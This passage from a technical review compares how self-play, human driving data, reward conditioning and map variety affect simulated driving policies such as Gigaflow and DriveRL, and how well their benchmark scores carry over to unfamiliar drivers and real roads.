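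When maps are plentiful, human driving data mainly helps policies handle unfamiliar drivers. Policies trained on 50,000 maps without human data had an at-fault collision rate about 1.5 percentage points higher in replayed human traffic than in self-play. Adding human data reduced this gap to about 0.2 points. It also made collisions less severe. In 10,000 ordinary scenes, the policy trained without human data caused 213 collisions, of which about 50 changed its car's speed by more than 24 km/h. The policy trained with human data caused 62, of which about one was that severe.

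### More training against the same kind of driver

Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench, a benchmark that varies the surrounding drivers while keeping the scenes the same. They trained their PPO policy by self-play for 10¹¹ steps, or about 320 years of driving, which took 20 hours on eight GPUs. The table gives results from the 1,000 interactive scenes and includes the at-fault collision rates of PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, for comparison.

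| Surrounding traffic | PPO score | PPO reached destination | PPO at-fault collisions | PDM-Closed at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driven by PPO, as in training | 59.45 | 96.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| IDM | 45.08 | 80.2% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Replayed human driving | 37.07 | 63.7% | 21.2% | 3.1% |

The scores are averages over three training runs, while the percentages appear to come from one of them. A failed drive scores nothing, and a successful one earns points for comfort (20% of the total), driving in the direction of the lane (50%) and staying near its centre (30%), so a score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of drives failed. The PPO policy's successful drives scored about 60 out of 100 in all three kinds of traffic, so almost all of the drop in score came from more drives failing.

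Some of the drop reflects harder traffic rather than unfamiliar traffic. PDM-Closed, which was never trained by self-play, also caused more collisions when PPO no longer drove the other cars. But its at-fault collision rate rose only about threefold between PPO-driven and replayed traffic, while the PPO policy's rose about fortyfold. Although PDM-Closed reached its destination in only 21% of drives in replayed traffic, the contrast suggests that the PPO policy had come to depend on the drivers it trained with.

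At-fault collisions account for only a fifth of the PPO policy's failures in IDM traffic, so a study that reported only those collisions would miss most failures. In about 15% of drives, the policy stayed on the road and caused no collision but still didn't arrive, because another car hit it or it ran out of time.

More training did not close the gap between PPO-driven and IDM traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues tested checkpoints of the policy from up to 10¹¹ training steps. Its at-fault collision rate was close to zero throughout in PPO-driven traffic, but stayed about ten times as high in IDM traffic and did not steadily improve. A second policy, whose more complex reward included comfort and lane-keeping, had an even larger gap.

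Training against recorded humans creates the opposite dependence to self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly in replayed traffic, where the policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3%. The rates were 0.8–1.2% when the policies drove among copies of themselves. Under both training methods, policies did best among the drivers they had practised with, even when those drivers never reacted to them.

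### Giving every simulated driver its own reward

Reward conditioning is a way of making copies of one policy behave differently. At the start of each episode, every simulated driver receives its own randomly drawn reward weights c. In the simplest form, its reward is

$$R_c = \sum_k c_k\, r_k,$$

where each r_k is one part of the reward, such as a collision or the distance from the lane centre. The driver also observes its own weights, so the policy becomes π(a | o, c) and can learn a different response for each set of weights.

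Suppose overtaking adds 0.05 to a driver's reward through earlier arrival but carries a 10% risk of a crash. If the crash penalty is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.01 and the driver should overtake. If the penalty is 1, the expected loss is 0.1 and it should wait. One network can therefore produce both pushy and patient drivers. After training, researchers can fix the reward weights to get the style they want.

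Distelzweig and colleagues used ten such settings, including a speed limit between 5 and 50 m/s and a collision penalty between 0 and 3. After training, they changed one setting at a time while the policy drove in IDM traffic. Halving the speed limit lowered the policy's average speed by 2.2 m/s. Reducing the collision penalty to a tenth raised its at-fault rate from 3.7% to 4.9%. Reducing the weight on lane alignment to a fiftieth had almost no effect.

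Sisask and colleagues also found that different weights produced different driving, but with less variety than the range of weights suggests. The penalty for hitting the road border ranged from 0 to 1. Cars with a very low penalty hit the border more often, but all cars with a penalty above 0.25 avoided it equally well, so about three quarters of the drivers behaved the same way around road edges.

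It is less clear whether this variety helps a policy deal with drivers it didn't train with. Distelzweig and colleagues describe reward conditioning as highly effective, based on Gigaflow's results. But in their own tests in IDM traffic, the reward-conditioned policy with normal settings had an at-fault rate of 3.7%, against 4.0% for the plain PPO policy. Over 1,000 scenes, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Both policies trained for 10¹¹ steps, but they also differed in their rewards and available actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning.

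Random reward weights also can't produce every kind of driver, such as one who is looking at a phone. The drivers have different rewards, but they share one network and learn together, so even an aggressive driver can learn to expect the reactions the others have learned. Gigaflow adds variation by including road users from bicycles to trucks, with different turning circles, and by making some drivers "blind", meaning that they don't observe other road users. These blind drivers behave more like replayed traffic than drivers with any choice of reward weights do.

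### A rule-based planner with a learned fallback

Distelzweig and colleagues used less compute by combining the PPO policy with PDM-Closed. At each step, PDM-Closed predicts that the other vehicles will keep their current velocity, simulates 15 candidate drives of four seconds each at various target speeds, and chooses the best. If every candidate crashes, leaves the road or makes no progress, the system switches to the PPO policy, simulates its eight most likely actions for one second each, and carries out the one with the highest score.

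This hybrid scored 74.0 in PPO-driven traffic, 57.1 in IDM traffic and 52.4 in replayed traffic, well above PPO alone in all three. Its at-fault collision rate was 0.8% in IDM traffic, compared with 4.0% for PPO alone, and 11.5% in replayed traffic, compared with 21.2%. The fallback ranks actions with the benchmark's scoring formula, which probably explains some of the increase in scores but not the drop in collisions.

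However, the hybrid was no less sensitive than PPO alone to the surrounding traffic. Both scored 22 points lower in replayed traffic than in PPO-driven traffic. In very cautious traffic, the hybrid had no advantage, scoring 39.1 against PPO's 40.1.

### Strong results on outside benchmarks

Several large systems have done much better on tests their developers did not design. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single Gigaflow policy on CARLA, nuPlan and the Waymo recordings. It beat the best earlier system on each, although those systems were specialised and Gigaflow used none of the benchmarks' recorded driving data. It scored 93 out of 100 on the standard CARLA routes and 93.8 in IDM traffic on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios.

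Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's synthetic maps, so the CARLA test did not involve new roads. The nuPlan and Waymo tests were stronger evidence of transfer because both the roads and the other drivers were new.

*TerraZero* (2026) reports an even higher Val14 score for a policy trained only by large-scale self-play. A related project, *TerraTransfer* (2026), used the same simulator to train a self-play policy on nuPlan's road maps. The training used no starting positions, destinations or vehicle movements from nuPlan's recordings. The simulator generated the destinations, pedestrians and obstacles.

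*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes DriveRL, a reinforcement-learning policy trained in 922,703 scenes from nuPlan. In half of the simulated worlds, the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and in the other half they replayed their recorded movements. A few of the other cars braked suddenly. Training took about 21 hours on 96 GPUs.

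DriveRL scored 95.2 on Val14 with replayed traffic and 94.3 with IDM traffic. On Test14-Hard, the set of scenes on which PDM-Closed does badly, it scored 90.0 and 89.2. The best other learned planner in the comparison scored about 77 in both. DriveRL even beat the recorded human drives, which scored 86.0 on Test14-Hard with replayed traffic. (The human drives score far lower in IDM traffic, but a recording cannot react when other cars change their behaviour.)

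These scores are impressive, but nuPlan tested DriveRL in new scenes with the same two kinds of traffic it had trained with. The results therefore don't show how well DriveRL copes with unfamiliar drivers. BehaviorBench does test this for self-play policies, by using replayed traffic.

Val14 is also too easy a benchmark to distinguish good policies from each other. PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, scores 92.1, less than two points below Gigaflow. *TerraZero* reports a score of 90.60 for CaRL, an earlier reinforcement-learning planner, while *DriveZero* reports 93.12. Because reported scores for the same planner can differ by 2.5 points, a one-point lead between papers is weak evidence that one planner is better.

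The nuPlan score also leaves out some dangerous behaviour, such as running red lights. When He and colleagues added a penalty for this, violations fell from 3.9% to 2.0%, but all six nuPlan scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points.

### Budget, roads or opponents?

The table compares four policies on Val14 with IDM traffic. The amounts of driving are estimates based on either the number of steps or the simulation speed and training time. The first row assumes that the nuPlan version of Distelzweig and colleagues' policy trained for as long as their Waymo version.

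| Policy | Roads in training | Other drivers in training | Driving in training | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distelzweig and colleagues' PPO | nuPlan | Copies with one reward | 320 years | 0.6 million | 67.2 |
| DriveRL | nuPlan | IDM and replayed | 330 years | 5.7 million | 94.3 |
| DriveRL with self-play | nuPlan | Copies, IDM and replayed | not comparable | 5.7 million | 93.9 |
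| Gigaflow | CARLA | Copies with varied rewards | 10,000 years | about 6 million | 93.8 |

Gigaflow's total is the 42 years of driving per hour that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report, multiplied by about ten days of training. That is about 30 times as much driving as the policy in the first row had. DriveRL matched Gigaflow's score with no more driving than that policy, so doing well on this test doesn't require as much as Gigaflow used. That much driving may still be necessary for a policy that, like Gigaflow, has never trained on nuPlan's roads or with IDM traffic.

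The maps can't explain the weak result in the first row, because that policy also trained on nuPlan maps. Self-play may well have contributed, though *TerraZero* shows that a policy trained that way can still score highly. The reward probably matters a great deal. Distelzweig and colleagues rewarded their policy only for arriving without crashing or leaving the road, while nuPlan also scores comfort and safe distances. Their policy scored 39 out of 100 on comfort and 63 on time to collision, compared with 99 and 96 for DriveRL. It also did worse on collisions, at 91 against 99, so the gap isn't only due to driving style. DriveRL's network was also about nine times as large.

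He and colleagues come closest to testing opponents separately. They trained versions of DriveRL in which the policy also controlled up to ten other cars. The best of these averaged 93.11 across the six nuPlan tests, and the version without self-play averaged 93.01. They suggest that self-play made no difference because the benchmark's traffic follows IDM and doesn't reward more natural interaction. That is plausible, but the self-play version also trained with a quarter as many simulated worlds and twice as many updates. Even a matched comparison would only show that self-play doesn't help in traffic the policy has already trained with.

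Extra variation can lower a benchmark score. Three other self-play versions, which added disturbances, data augmentation or both, averaged 92.2 to 92.4. The disturbances included noise in the car's movements and sudden braking by the car ahead. Training with these disturbances may make a policy safer on the road, but a test without them can't measure that benefit.

To test scene variety in a less familiar setting, He and colleagues also trained a second network, which uses only camera images, to copy DriveRL's driving. They then tested it, with no further training, on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with photorealistic scenes reconstructed from four other datasets. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes to the original 100,000 raised its overall score from 39.4 to 46.6. The score rose by 13 points on medium scenes and 9 on hard ones, but fell by one point on the most extreme scenes. The extra scenes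 were intentionally unlike the originals, but they also more than tripled the amount of data, so the test doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

The strongest evidence for training on varied roads comes from the best-controlled of these experiments, which kept the training budget fixed and changed only the maps. Repeated tests of the same policy during training provide the evidence against relying on budget alone. The evidence for varying the other drivers is mostly indirect. Policies clearly depend on the drivers they train with, but none of these experiments changed only the variety of those drivers and then tested the policies among unfamiliar ones. Training Gigaflow with and without varied reward weights, on the same maps and for the same number of steps, and then testing both versions in replayed and IDM traffic would fill that gap.

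### Policies trained on one city

Sisask and colleagues set out to build a system like Gigaflow for Tartu. Every training episode took place in a random 200-metre square of the city with 32 simulated road users, up to 48 stationary vehicles and some pedestrians. The road users had random sizes, reward weights and tyre grip. So although training used one map, it included far more road and many more traffic situations than ten nine-second scenes do.

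They trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters for eight to ten days each on one graphics processor. The simpler network ran faster and gathered 630 years of driving. The other was a Transformer, which compares all the objects around the car with one another, and it gathered only 57 years. On the Waymo recordings, the choice of network mattered more than this elevenfold difference in driving experience. The Transformer collided in 2.2% of scenarios, compared with 4.3% for the simpler network and 0.43% for Gigaflow.

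On the standard CARLA routes, the Transformer completed 84% of the distance on average and scored 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Many of the lost points came from running red lights and stop signs rather than from collisions. In 62% of the stop-sign violations the team watched, there was no other vehicle to give way to, and 14% of the violations were dangerous.

The more worrying failures involved other drivers who did not cooperate. On some routes, the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved. A copy of the policy might have backed off or squeezed past, but CARLA's rule-based driver waited. In 11% of the failures the team examined in the Waymo scenarios, the policy moved into another car's lane and that car hit it from the side or behind. In another 14%, a vehicle ahead or to the side braked and the policy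 ran into it.

Sisask and colleagues then staged 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and one at a stop line on a side road, with the policy driving both. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The policy had learned to negotiate with copies of itself instead of following right-of-way rules. This works as long as both cars run the same policy, but a human on the main road will usually expect the other car to wait.

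The policy treated pedestrians similarly. When someone was waiting at a crossing, it stopped in 39% of cases. When the person was already walking across, it yielded in 85% of cases, usually by passing behind them, and drove across in front of them in the other 15%.

The policy's shortcomings can't confidently be attributed to the single map, because the roads were not the only difference from Gigaflow. Sisask and colleagues' networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and their Transformer had less than a hundredth of the driving experience of Gigaflow's policy. During training, their policies also couldn't observe each car's steering and acceleration characteristics, which Gigaflow's policy could. Larger networks made little difference in their early experiments, but they did not train any of these for nearly as long as Gigaflow.

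### What carries over to real roads

Replayed traffic and IDM are both imperfect substitutes for human drivers. Some collisions with replayed drivers would not happen on a real road, where people would brake. IDM drivers don't make the kinds of mistakes people make, so those tests miss other collisions. A policy's collision rate among real drivers could fall between its rates in replayed and IDM traffic, or outside that range. Cornelisse and colleagues treat performance on real roads as an open question.

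Most of these policies also receive exact positions instead of sensor data. *Pictura* (2026) removes this advantage by training a self-play policy on rendered camera views for 50 billion steps. Its zero-shot test uses new road layouts from the Waymo recordings, but the other drivers are again controlled by self-play, so the test does not measure how well the policy handles unfamiliar drivers.

He and colleagues have gone furthest towards real use by running DriveRL on a small fleet of cars. They trained this version with self-play on the company's own recordings, randomised many conditions and mixed in imperfect detections from a real perception system. Self-play had brought no clear gain on nuPlan, but they chose it because rule-based and replayed cars don't respond as real drivers do. The policy in the cars therefore had different training data, simulated drivers and inputs from the policy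 with the high benchmark scores.

They demonstrated it on a crowded city road but report no distances or incident counts. This shows that a policy trained in simulation can handle dense real traffic at least for a while, but measuring how often it fails would take far more driving. The average American driver has one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a policy crashes no more often than that would require about 2.5 million km without such a crash.
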